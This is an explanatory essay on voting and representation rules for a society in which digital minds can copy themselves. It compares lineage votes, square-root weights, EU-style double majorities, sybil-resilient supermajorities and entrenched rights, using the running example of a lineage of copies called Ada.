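*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises Shulman and Bostrom for counting fast reproduction among the ways to become a super-beneficiary. Large numbers would increase digital minds' total well-being, but would not make any one of them better at turning resources into well-being. The post also questions whether some minds can feel more intense pleasure than others, since the most intense pleasure possible might be the same for every conscious mind. If so, digital minds could still have very large interests because they run faster, but not because they have a wider range of feeling.

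Vote weights that change with each pair of options could sometimes protect humans from super-beneficiaries. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all resources to humans, giving all to super-beneficiaries, and a compromise that gives humans 0.01% and super-beneficiaries the rest. They suggest that in a very rich future the compromise might be at least 90% as good for humans as having everything. Let *H* be what humans would gain from having everything, and *T* what super-beneficiaries would gain from having everything.

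- Against giving everything to humans, the compromise costs humans about 0.1*H* and brings the super-beneficiaries almost *T*. It wins if *T* is more than about a tenth of *H*.
- Against giving everything to super-beneficiaries, the compromise brings humans 0.9*H* and costs the others 0.0001*T*. It wins if *T* is less than 9,000 times *H*.

The compromise therefore wins over a wide range. But if the super-beneficiaries became numerous or intense enough to exceed the upper limit, they would vote to take the last 0.01% as well. The Forum post adds that Shulman and Bostrom don't explain how they arrive at 90%.

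### Who measures the interests?

We cannot tell from people's choices alone whose interests are stronger. If we multiply all the numbers that describe Ada's preferences by 1,000, she still makes the same choices. To compare her with Ben, officials need a common scale. Shulman and Bostrom mention methods that give every agent's preferences an equal say, so that no voter could count as having superhumanly strong preferences. But such methods could give a digital thermostat as much weight as a person.

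*Democracy beyond majoritarianism*, a post on the Less Wrong forum, concludes that comparing people's well-being is a political decision, because nobody can observe how sensitive another mind is. On this view, giving each person one vote means deciding to treat everyone as equally sensitive.

Copies may be the easiest minds to compare. A reader replying to the Effective Altruism Forum post suggests that if one person can compare two of her own experiences, we should be able to compare the experiences of two identical brains. The author doubts even this, since the same brain might feel different pain in a different body. Even if the method works, it would help officials compare one copy of Ada with another, but not Ada with Ben.

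Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that their principle is a guide, not a ready-made method. When discussing competence to vote, they allow unequal treatment only on grounds that officials can defend in public, such as a minimum age, because an official low score would humiliate whoever received it. A public ranking of how deeply people can feel might also humiliate those ranked low. Officials could instead use cruder signs of how much a decision affects someone, such as whether they live in the valley that the town may flood.

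Voters can manipulate crude signs of how much a decision affects them. Ada could rent a cottage in the valley, or sign a contract that would ruin her if the reservoir went ahead. The contract would give her a real interest, so even a perfect assessor would have to count it unless the law excluded interests acquired after the proposal. Angell and Huseby would exclude offensive interests, such as a wish to harm others, but that would not exclude Ada's interest in avoiding ruin.

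A maker of minds could do this on a larger scale by designing a voter who would suffer terribly if the town rejected the maker's plan. Ignoring that suffering would wrong the new mind, which did not choose its design, but counting it would reward the maker. Even a complete ban on copying would not prevent this, because one such mind could be enough to decide the vote.

### How much do rough estimates help?

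Flanigan and colleagues ask what a voting rule can achieve if each voter's stake in the decision is roughly known. In their example, a city votes on whether to allow taller buildings. A tenth of the residents are renters who may lose their homes, and each would gain 100 if the plan passed. The rest are homeowners, who would each gain 1 if it failed. With equal votes, the plan fails by nine to one, although passing it would do more than ten times as much good as rejecting it. If votes are weighted by stake, it passes by 1,000 to 90 for every 100 residents.

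The researchers then consider elections with *m* options in which voters rank the options but nobody knows exactly how much they value each one. With only the rankings, a rule that doesn't use chance can pick an option that does almost no good compared with the best. Suppose officials also know the gap between how much each voter values their best and worst options. If they weight each vote by this gap and choose the option with the most weighted first choices, the winner always provides at least 1/*m* of the greatest possible total well-being. No rule without chance can guarantee more than 1/(*m* − 1). With ten options, the guarantee is a tenth and the upper limit is a ninth. This guarantee is much weaker than the theorem's perfect ranking, but it requires one number per voter instead of 45.

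Errors in estimating voters' interests weaken the guarantee only in proportion to their size. If officials overestimate some voters' interests by up to a factor of three relative to others', a guarantee of a tenth falls to a thirtieth at worst. This is encouraging for renters and homeowners, whose interests officials can probably rank correctly, but less so for digital minds, where an estimate could be wrong by a factor of thousands.

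Flanigan and colleagues also propose a method for when officials know nothing about voters' interests. Each voter gets an equal budget to divide among several elections, under a rule like that of quadratic voting. This resembles Goodin and Tanasoca's equal total. Voters then reveal which elections matter most to them, if they rank options honestly, know nothing about how others will vote, and believe that their influence grows in proportion to the weight they use. The guarantee weakens as voters differ more in how much they have at stake overall, so organisers should choose elections that together give everyone something important to vote on. For example, a vote on public transport, which matters most to people without cars, could be paired with one on potholes.

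All these proofs take the list of voters as given and add up the well-being of everyone on it. If Ada copies herself, the rules still choose good options for the larger population, and by that standard her lineage's growing power is correct.

*Proportionality in its place* (Tanasoca, 2025) examines an alternative to official weights. Everyone would keep an equal vote, but before voting they would weigh each person's claim by how much the decision affects that person. If 9,000 Adas did this sincerely, they would vote for heat on a freezing night even if they preferred to run their computers. But the rule would not make them do this, and they would still have 90% of the votes if they voted for their own convenience.

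## What if each lineage or constituency has fixed seats?

Officials can avoid measuring anyone's interests by deciding in advance how much power each group gets. They could give every lineage one vote, however many members it has, or reserve seats for broad constituencies, such as half for humans and half for digital minds. They could also use *degressive proportionality*, under which larger groups get more votes, but fewer per member. One version gives a group of *n* members √*n* votes.

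The table shows the share of votes or seats that Ada's lineage would have if her 1,000 neighbours were all human.

| Members of Ada's lineage | One vote per lineage | Square-root votes | Half the seats for digital minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3.1% | 50% |
| 9,000 | 0.1% | 8.7% | 50% |
| Power of each of 9,000 Adas, relative to a neighbour | 1/9,000 | about 1/95 | 1/9 |

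With one vote per lineage, Ada's share stays at 1/1,001. Each of 9,000 Adas holds 1/9,000 of that vote, so a neighbour has 9,000 times as much voting power as an Ada. In the US Senate, every state has two seats. The 2020 census counted about 39.5 million people in California and 577,000 in Wyoming, so a Wyoming resident has about 69 times as much representation in the Senate as a Californian. The ratio between a neighbour and an Ada is about 130 times as large.

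### Sharing one vote

*Ideas wanted* proposes dividing voting power with each copy, which would hold a lineage to one vote in total. If copies start out with their maker's opinions, the balance of votes then shifts only when somebody changes their mind.

Officials could divide a lineage's vote equally among all its members and recalculate whenever someone joins, or each person could split only her own share with the copies she makes. Suppose Ada copies herself once, so that two Adas have half a vote each. The first then makes 8,998 more copies, and the second makes none. Equal division cuts the second Ada's vote from a half to 1/9,000. If people split only their own shares, she keeps her half, and the other 8,999 Adas share the other half.

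Equal sharing treats the Adas alike, but it gives factions within the lineage a reason to copy themselves. If 6,000 Adas oppose the night-time shutdown of the computing centre and 3,000 support it, a majority vote within the lineage goes against the shutdown. The 3,000 can reverse this by making two copies each, which gives them 9,000 members against 6,000. Letting each Ada cast her own fraction of the vote would not prevent this, since the same copying would raise the supporters' share of the lineage's vote from one-third to three-fifths. A thief who stole one Ada, changed her opinions and copied her enough times could take over the lineage's vote in the same way.

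If each person splits only her own share of the vote, extra copies bring no advantage within the lineage either. But the copies may end up with very unequal votes. If Ada starts with one vote and makes ten copies one at a time, giving each copy half of what she has left, the first gets half a vote and the tenth gets 1/1,024 of a vote, even if the copies are otherwise alike.

One vote per lineage might suit the way emulations organise themselves. Hanson calls all the copies of one original human a *clan*, and expects emulations to trust their clans more than we trust our families. Clans would discourage arguments among their members and act as units in politics. But Hanson also expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans. With one vote per clan and one per human adult, a village of 1,001 adults would outvote all the workers in those clans.

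### When does a new mind start a new lineage?

If each lineage has one vote, Ada gains no votes from ordinary copies, but she gains one for each mind that officials accept as the founder of a new lineage. She could outvote her 1,000 neighbours by founding 1,000 lineages in addition to her own. She would need 1,001 minds in all, the same number as under one vote per head. The rule therefore resists copying only as well as officials can tell a copy from a new person.

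Schwitzgebel's continuum between duplication and birth has no obvious place to draw that line. If officials required a founder to differ from every existing mind in 5% of its parameters, makers could create minds that differ by 5.1%. Requiring two parents would not help much, because two Adas could blend their identical starting parameters, and their child would differ from them only by the variation they chose to add.

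Officials could define lineages by ancestry alone, so every descendant of Ada would always belong to her lineage. This would stop her from founding new ones, but her children would never have full votes of their own, while human children would get theirs at eighteen. Applying the same rule to humans would put the whole species in one lineage, because all humans have common ancestors.

A third test could be whether the new mind votes independently of its maker. If it agreed with Ada only half the time, creating it would bring her no votes on average. But someone in *Ideas wanted* objected that if a government decided how children must differ from their parents so that they would vote differently, it might as well set policy itself. Ada could also design children who disagreed with her only on questions she didn't care about.

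Society could make founding a lineage slow and expensive instead of judging the new mind. Schwitzgebel discusses a "Policy of Humanlike Design", under which AI systems would reproduce with costs and delays like ours. If Ada had to spend eighteen years raising each child, and could predict its politics no better than human parents can, she would gain no more votes from having children than they do. Schwitzgebel concedes that AI persons might find this needlessly restrictive. For example, they couldn't choose a ready-made adolescent from a library.

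### Counting similar voters for less

Officials could avoid drawing a line between copies and new people by giving each voter less weight the more other voters resemble her. A simple rule scores the similarity between any two voters from 0 to 1 and gives each voter a weight of

1 / (the sum of her similarities to all voters, including herself).

If 9,000 identical minds resembled nobody else, each would have a weight of 1/9,000, and together they would have one vote.

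Unrelated people resemble each other too, so the humans' weights also fall. Suppose officials compare 100 yes-or-no traits, and two unrelated people typically share 50 of them. Each of the 1,000 humans then has a similarity of 0.5 to every other human and to every Ada, and the 9,000 identical Adas still have 83% of the total weight.

Officials could protect unrelated people by ignoring any similarity below 95%. The identical Adas would still share one vote, but Ada could easily avoid the discount by choosing 40 traits she doesn't care about, such as whether she likes jazz or gets up early, and setting them at random in each copy. Any two Adas would then share about 80 of the 100 traits, so each would count as a separate voter, although they would all still vote the same way.

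| Rule | Share of 9,000 identical Adas | Share of 9,000 Adas with 40 random traits |
|---|---|---|
| Count all similarity | 83% | 85% |
| Count only similarity above 95% | 0.1% | 90% |

Officials could look only at traits that affect how people vote, but then they would also take votes away from unrelated people who share a political outlook.

Another proposal in *Ideas wanted* would discount similar memories instead of similar voters. Every mind would contribute some of its memories to an artificial representative, who would then know what it was like to be poor or to lose a child. Because the designers would merge duplicate memories, a thousand new copies could contribute little more than one person. Ada could send her copies out to collect different experiences, but each copy would then have something of her own for the representative to learn from.

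### Separate seats for humans and digital minds

If seats are divided between humans and digital minds, nobody has to define a lineage. On a 100-seat council with 50 seats for each group, Ada's lineage can never have more than 50. But she has all 50 even when she is alone, which gives her 1,000 times as much representation as each of her human neighbours. Representation becomes more equal as she copies herself, until there are 1,000 Adas and each has as much as a neighbour. With 9,000, each has only a ninth as much. Whatever their numbers, either group can block any change that the other wants.

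Shulman and Bostrom warn that favouring humans over digital minds of equal moral status might resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. People often favour members of their own community over strangers, but this preference would not exclude digital minds who worked alongside us as advisers or administrators. They nevertheless think that preserving some human privileges could be a defensible compromise. They compare it to protecting minorities that are expensive to support, and give the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family as examples.

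Reserved seats protect humans from Ada, but they don't protect other digital minds from her. Suppose 900 of her neighbours are human and 100 are unrelated digital minds who never copy themselves and all oppose her.

| Members of Ada's lineage | Share of digital voters | Seats if digital voters elect members proportionally | Seats if their majority fills all 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.5 | 0 |
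| 101 | just over 50% | 25 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 91% | 45 | 50 |
| 9,000 | 99% | 49 | 50 |

If a majority of the digital minds fills all their seats, Ada's lineage needs only 101 members to control half the council, whereas it would need 1,001 to win an ordinary election against all her neighbours. She could then pass any law with the support of one human council member. Under proportional elections she would gain seats more slowly, but the other 100 digital minds would still lose almost all of theirs.

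An uploaded human could also capture the human seats. Bostrom and Shulman hold that a person can survive as an emulation of their own brain. If Ben uploads himself and stays on the human register, he can add copies of himself to it until they outnumber the other humans. If uploading moves him to the digital register, he loses his protection against Ada, even though he is still the same person on Bostrom and Shulman's account.

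Groups can gain seats by dividing as well. Digital minds might argue that emulations differ enough from other AI systems for each kind to deserve its own 50 seats. If they succeeded, digital minds would have 100 of the 150 seats. Square-root votes reward division just as a shared credit budget does under quadratic voting. A lineage of 9,000 has about 95 votes, but it would have about 285 if officials recognised it as nine lineages of 1,000.

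### Why square roots?

The statistician Lionel Penrose proposed square-root weights in 1946, with the newly founded United Nations in mind. Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2015) explain the reasoning in *On the Democratic Weights of Nations*. Each country's citizens vote among themselves, and a delegate then casts the country's votes in an assembly. A citizen changes the final result only if her vote decides the national result and her country's votes decide the result in the assembly.

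Penrose assumed that everyone votes independently and is equally likely to choose yes or no. In a country with *n* voters, where *n* is odd, one citizen decides the national result if the others split evenly. Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2018), in *Fair Representation and a Linear Shapley Rule*, give the probability of this as approximately

√(2/(π*n*)).

Each citizen's chance of deciding the national result is about 8% with 101 voters and about 0.8% with 10,001, so it is only ten times smaller in a country with about 100 times as many voters. If the larger country's delegate had 100 times as much power in the assembly, its citizens would have ten times as much influence as those of the smaller one. To make citizens equal, a delegate's power should rise with √*n*, where *n* is the country's number of voters. *Physics for fairer voting* (Życzkowski, Slomczyński and Zastawniak, 2006) explains that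 this cancels the factor of 1/√*n* in each citizen's chance.

The Treaty of Nice gave members of the Council of the European Union votes roughly in proportion to the square root of their populations, and the Council could use these weights until 2017. Germany had 15.9% of the population and 8.2% of the votes, while Malta had 0.1% of the population and 0.9% of the votes.

Penrose's argument concerns a delegate's power, meaning the chance of deciding the result, which can be far out of proportion to the delegate's number of votes. In *LS Penrose's limit theorem*, Lindner and Machover examine Penrose's claim that, under certain conditions, power and votes become proportional as the number of delegates grows. A single very large lineage can prevent this. Suppose the 9,000 Adas and their 1,000 neighbours each choose a side by tossing a fair coin, and the Adas' delegate casts the lineage's 95 votes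 for the side most Adas chose. The neighbours' votes for and against typically differ by about 32, so the delegate's 95 votes decide the result 99.7% of the time.

Each Ada has a 0.84% chance of deciding how the delegate votes, and therefore nearly the same chance of deciding the final result. Each neighbour's chance is about 0.03%. The square-root rule was supposed to make these chances equal, but each Ada has about 30 times as much influence as a neighbour. Reducing the delegate's votes from 95 to about 50 would make their influence roughly equal.

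### When members of a group think alike

Adas who always agree don't behave like independent voters. Their internal vote is never close, so no single Ada ever decides how the delegate votes.

Kurz and colleagues (2015) examine what happens when members of a constituency tend to agree. In their model, an assembly chooses a number, such as a tax rate. Each delegate wants the number that the median member of their constituency prefers, and the assembly adopts the weighted median of the delegates' positions.

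If voters are independent, the model also gives square-root weights, but for a different reason. Larger constituencies have more predictable medians, so their delegates are more often near the centre. With equal weights, the delegate of a constituency four times as large decides the result twice as often, but each of its members is a quarter as likely to be the median. To give individuals equal influence, the delegate should decide four times as often, which requires twice the weight.

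If the people in each constituency also share some influence on their opinions, the larger constituency loses most of its advantage, because adding people who lean the same way doesn't bring the median closer to the centre. Even a correlation of 1% between the opinions of two people in the same constituency has this effect. With constituencies of 10,000 and 40,000 people, the larger should then have 3.98 times the weight of the smaller instead of twice, by Kurz and colleagues' formula for normally distributed opinions, which is almost proportional to population.

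The result holds for assemblies with many constituencies, none of which dominates. Kurz and colleagues' 2018 paper refines it for smaller assemblies by making each delegate's Shapley–Shubik index, rather than their number of votes, proportional to population. It also reports a similar pattern in research with other aims. To maximise total well-being, for instance, delegates need weights proportional to the square root of population if voters are independent, but proportional to population itself if everyone in a constituency wants the same thing. Kirsch and Langner (2012) study the question in *The fate of the square root law for correlated voting* with spin systems, which physicists use to describe how the atoms in a magnet align with each other.

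For a lineage that votes as one, this research points back towards proportional weights, which would give 9,000 Adas 90% of the votes. This doesn't justify copying, because the research is only about how to treat members equally once the size of each constituency is given. But it removes Penrose's reason for giving the Adas less than a proportional share. Kurz and colleagues point out that if all voters were interchangeable, nobody should object to redrawing constituencies to make them equal in size. Similarly, there would be little reason to group the Adas by lineage if they voted independently, and if they are alike enough to justify grouping them, Penrose's argument for square roots no longer applies.

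Degressive weights could still protect minorities. Kurz and colleagues mention work by Koriyama and others that assumes diminishing returns from winning, so a person who rarely gets their way gains more from another victory than a person who usually does. This assumption favours degressive weights, but it may not protect a small minority very much. Suppose a person's well-being rises with the square root of the share of decisions they win, and the 9,000 Adas disagree with their 1,000 neighbours about everything. Total well-being is then highest if the neighbours win about one decision in 82.

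### When opponents add to a delegate's weight

Some counties give each town a representative but weight the representatives' votes by population, according to Prisoners of the Census, a website about the US census and political representation. Wodak (2024) argues in *The Perversity of Weighted Voting* that such systems violate both participation and monotonicity, the principle that more support should never make an option lose.

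Ada's lineage shows how this can happen under square-root weights. Suppose the neighbours vote 545 to 455 against a new bridge, while 6,000 Adas want it and 3,000 don't. The Adas' delegate casts about 95 votes for the bridge, which passes by 550 to 545. The 3,000 opponents helped it pass by staying on the lineage's register. If they had left, the delegate would have had only about 77 votes, and the bridge would have failed by 545 to 532.

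The Adas can avoid this by voting directly. If each casts her own 1/95 of a vote, the 3,000 opponents add about 32 votes against the bridge, and it fails. But without a delegate, no Ada can decide an internal result, so her smaller vote isn't offset in the way Penrose's argument describes. She has 1/95 of the influence of a neighbour who votes on the same question.

The definition of population also matters. Kurz and colleagues note that seats can be allocated by the number of residents, eligible voters or registered voters. If delegates' weights depended on the number of residents, new copies of Ada would add weight to their lineage's delegate even if they were not yet allowed to vote, and the older Adas would choose how to use that weight.

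### Did the lineage choose to grow?

All these rules give the least power to individuals in the largest groups, even after the members of a group have come to differ. If Schwitzgebel's two Shriyas share one vote, the one at home with the baby has half as much say over nursery funding as the unrelated parent next door. In a lineage of 9,000, an Ada who has become a nurse and changed her politics would need all 8,999 other Adas to agree with her to match one neighbour's vote.

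One member of a lineage can make copies against the wishes of the rest, so a defender of the rule can't simply reply that the lineage chose to grow. If the Adas share their vote equally, the Ada who stopped after one copy loses nearly all her voting power because her sister made 8,998 more, though she is no more responsible for those copies than a woman is for her brother's ten children.

The reply is more convincing if each Ada splits only her own share of the vote, because no Ada then loses voting power when another copies herself. New copies still start with very small shares, but if their original copied herself freely, they at least remember deciding to do it. A copy made by a thief has no such memory, and the rule would still split the original's share between the two of them unless officials made an exception. If officials gave every stolen copy a full vote, Ada could gain votes by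 arranging for a thief to copy her.

*Ideas wanted* includes a proposal to penalize anyone who creates an illegal copy by transferring all of their rights, including property, to the copy. This would protect a single copy, but 100 copies would still have only one vote to share. Another participant doubted that the penalty would deter anyone, because Ada, before copying herself, would have no reason to care more about the future original than about the future copy.

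Officials could give a copy a full vote once she had become a different person, but they would have to decide what counts as different. Schwitzgebel imagines two duplicates who separated twenty years ago and have since lived almost identical lives, and asks whether those years of independent life make each one's death matter separately, however similar they remain. The same question arises about their votes. A test based on personality would still count them as one voter, although each has had her own friends, work and family. A test based on twenty years of independent life would give each of them a full vote, but it would also give one to each of 9,000 Adas whom someone had created to win an election twenty years later.

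## Do combined rules resist copying better?

A town could avoid choosing between persons and lineages by counting every vote twice, once by person and once by lineage. Each person has one vote in the *head-count chamber*, each lineage has one vote in the *lineage chamber*, and a measure becomes law only if it wins a majority in both.

With 9,000 members, Ada's lineage wins the head-count chamber by 9,000 to 1,000 and loses the lineage chamber by 1 to 1,000. The table shows how many people each side has to win over if the Adas all vote together.

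| Members of Ada's lineage | Neighbours the Adas need to pass a law | Neighbours the Adas need to block a law | Adas the neighbours need to pass a law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| 500 | 500 | 250 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0 | 1 |
| 9,000 | 500 | 0 | 4,001 |

Copying doesn't help Ada pass a law, but it helps her block one. With every two copies, she needs one fewer ally to block a law, and at 1,000 members she can block it alone. A law must pass both chambers, so she only has to defeat it in the one where numbers matter.

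If the neighbours are divided, Ada can block laws with far fewer copies. If each neighbour votes by coin toss, a measure that 100 Adas oppose passes less than 0.1% of the time, while one they support passes about 51% of the time. Under simple majority rule, 100 Adas would almost always get the result they wanted in both cases.

### When the chambers disagree

The value of this veto depends on what happens after a split vote. Suppose 9,000 Adas and their 1,000 neighbours disagree about a proposal.

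| If the chambers disagree | Adas want the change | Neighbours want the change |
|---|---|---|
| The status quo stands | fails | fails |
| The head-count chamber decides | passes | fails |
| The lineage chamber decides | fails | passes |
| A coin toss decides | passes half the time | passes half the time |

If one chamber decides when the chambers disagree, the other is only advisory. A coin toss favours neither side, but it rewards copying. If Ada's neighbours are united against her, her chance of getting her way rises from zero when she is alone to one half once her lineage has 1,001 members.

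Elected members could also settle the matter in a joint sitting, but the result would then depend on the relative sizes of the chambers. If each chamber has 100 seats, and the Adas hold 90 in the head-count chamber and none in the lineage chamber, they lose 110 to 90. If the head-count chamber has 200 seats and the Adas still hold 90% of them, they win 180 to 120.

Leaving the status quo in place favours whoever likes the existing law. For example, the neighbours cannot switch off the computing centre at night if it already runs all night, and the Adas cannot open it at night if it already closes then.

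Copying can also change what an existing law does. Suppose the town pays every resident $100 a year. Before Ada copies herself, she receives $100 of the $100,100 total. Once her lineage has 9,000 members, it receives $900,000 of $1 million without having to pass a new law, and its veto prevents the neighbours from repealing the payment.

The town could make such laws expire unless both chambers renewed them. The neighbours could then end the payment by refusing to renew it, but the Adas could do the same to any expiring law the neighbours relied on, such as the one that funds the fire brigade.

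### The double majority in the European Union

The Council of the European Union, where a minister represents each member state, already combines a count of states with a count of population. According to the Council's *Qualified majority*, about 80% of EU legislation passes under a rule that requires votes in favour from at least 55% of the states, currently 15 of 27, and those states must represent at least 65% of the EU's population. An abstention counts as a vote against.

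If the town's head-count chamber used the 65% threshold, Ada would have a veto at 539 members instead of 1,000. In general, if a law needs the support of at least a fraction *t* of all persons, a united lineage can block the 1,000 others once it has more than

1,000 × (1 − *t*)/*t*

members. Because the lineage chamber already prevents the Adas from passing laws alone, the town could safely set *t* below one-half. At one-third, Ada would need 2,001 members for a veto, and at one-tenth she would need 9,001. That is still only a few more doublings.

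The Council also requires at least four states to vote against a measure to block it, however many people they represent, and this rule could help more. Petróczy and Csató (2026), in *Voting Power in the Council of the European Union*, leave it out of their calculations because it affects only 21 of at least 67 million possible blocking coalitions. Germany, the largest state, has 18.59% of the population, so even without the rule it could not block a measure alone unless the population threshold rose to about 82%. A lineage in Ada's town can grow until it is able to block measures alone under any such threshold, so requiring a minimum number of opposing lineages would matter a great deal there.

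If the town also set the minimum at four, Ada would need only three allies to recover her veto. Four states are about 15% of 27, and the same proportion of 1,001 lineages is 149, so she would need 148 allies if the minimum were scaled to the town. Without copies, she would need 350 allies to block a law under the 65% threshold, so copying would still help her, but it would not give her a veto by herself. The drawback is that 1,000 united neighbours could pass any law over the objections of 9,000 Adas.

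The EU's trade agreement with Mercosur, a South American trade bloc, shows how a blocking position can win concessions. In December 2025 the agreement failed to reach a qualified majority. According to The Brussels Times' *EU governments approve controversial Mersocur trade deal after 25 years of talks*, the president of the European Commission then proposed changes to the agreement's agricultural provisions to win over Italy. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that the agreement passed in January 2026 with the support of 21 states and 68.8% of the population. Italy has about 13% of the population, so without it the share would have been about 55%, well short of the threshold.

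Ada could bargain in the same way. If the neighbours urgently needed a new bridge, the Adas could refuse to approve it until the town cut the price of electricity. A lineage with a veto can therefore obtain laws that it could not pass alone.

An assembly can still pass measures when it must meet two thresholds. Petróczy and Csató calculate that only 13.2% of possible combinations of EU states could pass a measure under the Council's two thresholds, compared with half under a simple majority of states. But von Ondarza (2026), in *A year of Council votes*, counts 97 public votes between July 2025 and July 2026, of which 52 were unanimous and only 26 had any votes against. This record may make the system look more effective than it is, since governments usually vote only after they have largely agreed, and the public votes never include a rejection.

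The town would also face a trade-off in setting its thresholds. A Franco-German working group suggested requiring 60% of the states and 60% of the population. This would weaken the large states' power to block, just as a lower head-count threshold would weaken Ada's. But it would also require 17 states instead of 15, and Petróczy and Csató find that the proportion of winning combinations would fall to 8.4%.

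The EU's experience comes from groups whose sizes change slowly. The Council updates its population figures every year, and no government can double its population before the next update. If a town also updated its figures once a year, Ada would have until each update to make copies.

### Two combinations for blockchain organisations

*Concave is the New Linear* recommends combined rules for decentralised autonomous organisations, where people can evade square-root voting by splitting their tokens among many wallets. One of its proposals pairs a square-root chamber with a chamber that gives one vote per token. An attacker who captured the square-root chamber by splitting tokens would still have to buy enough tokens to win the other.

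The protection against passing proposals also holds for real copies, because dividing shares among copies creates no new shares. Even if Ada's lineage grew large enough to control the square-root chamber, it could only block proposals.

Someone with many tokens could create a deadlock by splitting them among wallets to capture the square-root chamber, which would cost a small fraction of what capturing the token chamber would. Someone who owned half the tokens could block everything in the token chamber without splitting them.

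The other proposal adds an *identity quorum*. A measure must reach a threshold of square-root votes and also receive yes votes from at least *k* verified people. This quorum counts only yes votes, so opponents cannot help a measure pass by voting against it, as they can under an ordinary turnout requirement.

An identity quorum depends on giving each person only one credential, but this limit does not stop real copies. If *k* is 500, the 9,000 Adas meet the quorum without any neighbours.

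The quorum could instead require yes votes from 500 different lineages. Combined with one vote per share, this would remove even the veto that members can gain by copying themselves under the two-chamber rule, since new copies would add neither shares nor lineages. But officials would again need a reliable register of lineages, and the copies would have very little say.

A system with two chambers also needs people to stay interested in both. Optimism, a blockchain project, divided power between a Token House for token holders and a Citizens' House. *The Future of Optimism Governance* describes how the project tried to avoid deadlock by giving each house some decisions of its own, letting one house veto the other's proposals on some matters, and requiring joint approval on the rest. Optimism later paused the Citizens' House. A reply to *Governance Update #12* lists declining participation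 as one reason and raises the concern that wealthy token holders could now take control.

### A larger majority for change

A town that cannot identify lineages could keep a single chamber and require a larger majority for change. Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, study this remedy for votes cast under false names. They call a rule *safe* if fake voters can never change the status quo against the wishes of the genuine majority, and *live* if the genuine voters can still change it when they are united, whatever the fake voters do.

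As before, a proposal needs more than (1 + *s*)/2 of all ballots if a fraction *s* of them is fake. If 100 of 1,000 ballots are fake, the proposal needs at least 551 votes. If all the fakes support it, it still needs at least 451 of the 900 genuine votes, which is a majority. If all the fakes oppose it, it needs at least 551 of the genuine votes, or about 61%.

The share of genuine votes needed to pass a change rises to just over 75% when 20% of the ballots are fake, and to about 93% when 30% are. When at least a third of the ballots are fake, they can block every change but cannot force one through.

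This aim is weaker than false-name-proofness because an extra ballot can still change a close result. Because the aim is weaker, the rule can avoid the near-unanimity that false-name-proof rules require.

Officials need to know roughly how many voters are fake, but they don't have to identify each one. Shahaf and colleagues suggest estimating the number by checking a random sample of voters and adding a margin for error.

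They also adapt the idea to votes on a number. Suppose the neighbours' hall is at 19 degrees and nine ballots ask for 18, 19, 20, 21, 22, 23, 24, 30 and 30. The median is 22, which is above the current temperature, so officials who think that up to two ballots are fake discard the two highest and take the median of the rest, which is 21. The hall moves to 21 degrees, and if the two ballots for 30 were fake, they have not pushed it past the genuine voters' median.

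Low turnout makes the fakes more dangerous, since they always vote. Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020), in *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, treat the larger majority as a way of adding imaginary votes for the status quo, and ask how many a society needs when some genuine voters stay at home. Let *s* be the fakes' share of everyone on the register, and *a* the share who are genuine but abstain. They prove that a rule can be both safe and live only if

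3*s* + 2*a* < 1.

With 10% fakes, fewer than 35% of those on the register may abstain. The limit is this strict because every abstainer might oppose the proposal. If abstainers share the opinions of the genuine voters who turn out, the condition relaxes to 3*s* + *a* < 1, so fakes must cast less than a third of the ballots. If only half of Ada's neighbours voted, a lineage of 250 would be enough to cast a third.

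### When the extra voters are persons

We can apply the same threshold to copies by treating every Ada as a fake. With *n* Adas and 1,000 neighbours, a measure then needs more than 500 + *n* votes, so even if every Ada supports it, more than 500 neighbours must too. But 500 or more Adas can block any measure by all voting against it.

This is close to the result of the two-chamber rule, where Ada gains a veto at 1,000 members. The larger majority brings the veto one doubling earlier, but officials only have to estimate the number of copies, perhaps from hardware sales, and do not need to know which voters are copies.

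Requiring a larger majority also gives every ballot equal weight, including those of copies. When the extra voters are fake, the threshold is justified because it protects the majority of genuine voters. That justification changes with copies, because everyone on the register is then a genuine voter. If 900 residents and 100 copies vote on a proposal and 540 of the 1,000 support it, the proposal fails even though most of the people it concerns want it.

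Protecting the neighbours from being outvoted by one person's copies is a good reason for the threshold when the copies vote as a bloc. If the copies divide evenly, their votes cancel out, and the larger required majority only makes change harder.

Requiring a large majority to change a law is also likely to obstruct copies more than anyone else. Most existing laws predate the copies, so they have more to change. If an old law gives a copy's wages to her maker, for example, a maker who profits from it can block repeal with a minority of the votes.

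### Rights that no vote can remove

A town that limits the copies' power could compensate them with rights that no majority can repeal. It might ban deleting or editing a mind without her consent and guarantee each copy her own wages. If the lineage chamber then voted to erase the Adas and sell their hardware, the vote would have no legal force.

Bostrom and Shulman think the most important purpose of their non-discrimination principles is to prevent an abused subordinate caste of digital minds. They accept that reaching an arrangement most people can live with may require society to limit how it applies those principles. Unequal votes with strong guarantees might be such an arrangement.

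The guarantees must not give Ada another reason to copy herself. If every mind has a right to free hardware, she can make 9,000 copies and have the town pay for their hardware. A right to safe storage would be much cheaper, since the town could pause copies who ran out of money instead of deleting them, but a copy who is never restarted gains little from it.

The main objection is that people without power cannot rely on their rights. Suppose the constitution allows 90% of lineages to amend it. The neighbours are 99.9% of the lineages, so they can remove every protection the Adas have. Even if nobody can amend the text, officials have to interpret it, and someone has to pay for enforcement. The neighbours could leave the rights in place but stop funding the inspectors.

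Enforcement matters especially for digital minds because, as Bostrom and Shulman point out, an owner could imprison, mistreat or alter them inside a computer without anyone outside noticing. They suggest something like child protection services, and digital minds that work as inspectors and forget everything they saw except whether a crime was taking place. This could protect privacy, but the inspectors would still answer to whoever appointed them.

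Bostrom and Shulman also describe a way to make guarantees harder to abandon. Society could build "treaty bots", AI systems committed to enforcing an agreement, and copy them exactly so that their commitment never weakened. They could defend minority rights long after the majority had lost interest, but they could also enforce a tyranny. Bostrom and Shulman warn against making too many permanent choices early.

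The weaker side would also have to trust the treaty bots. If the neighbours built them, the Adas would need enough skill to find any hidden flaw. The two sides could build them together, but that fails if either can hide something from the other. If the bots were persons, they would be a lineage of their own, with votes in the head-count chamber.

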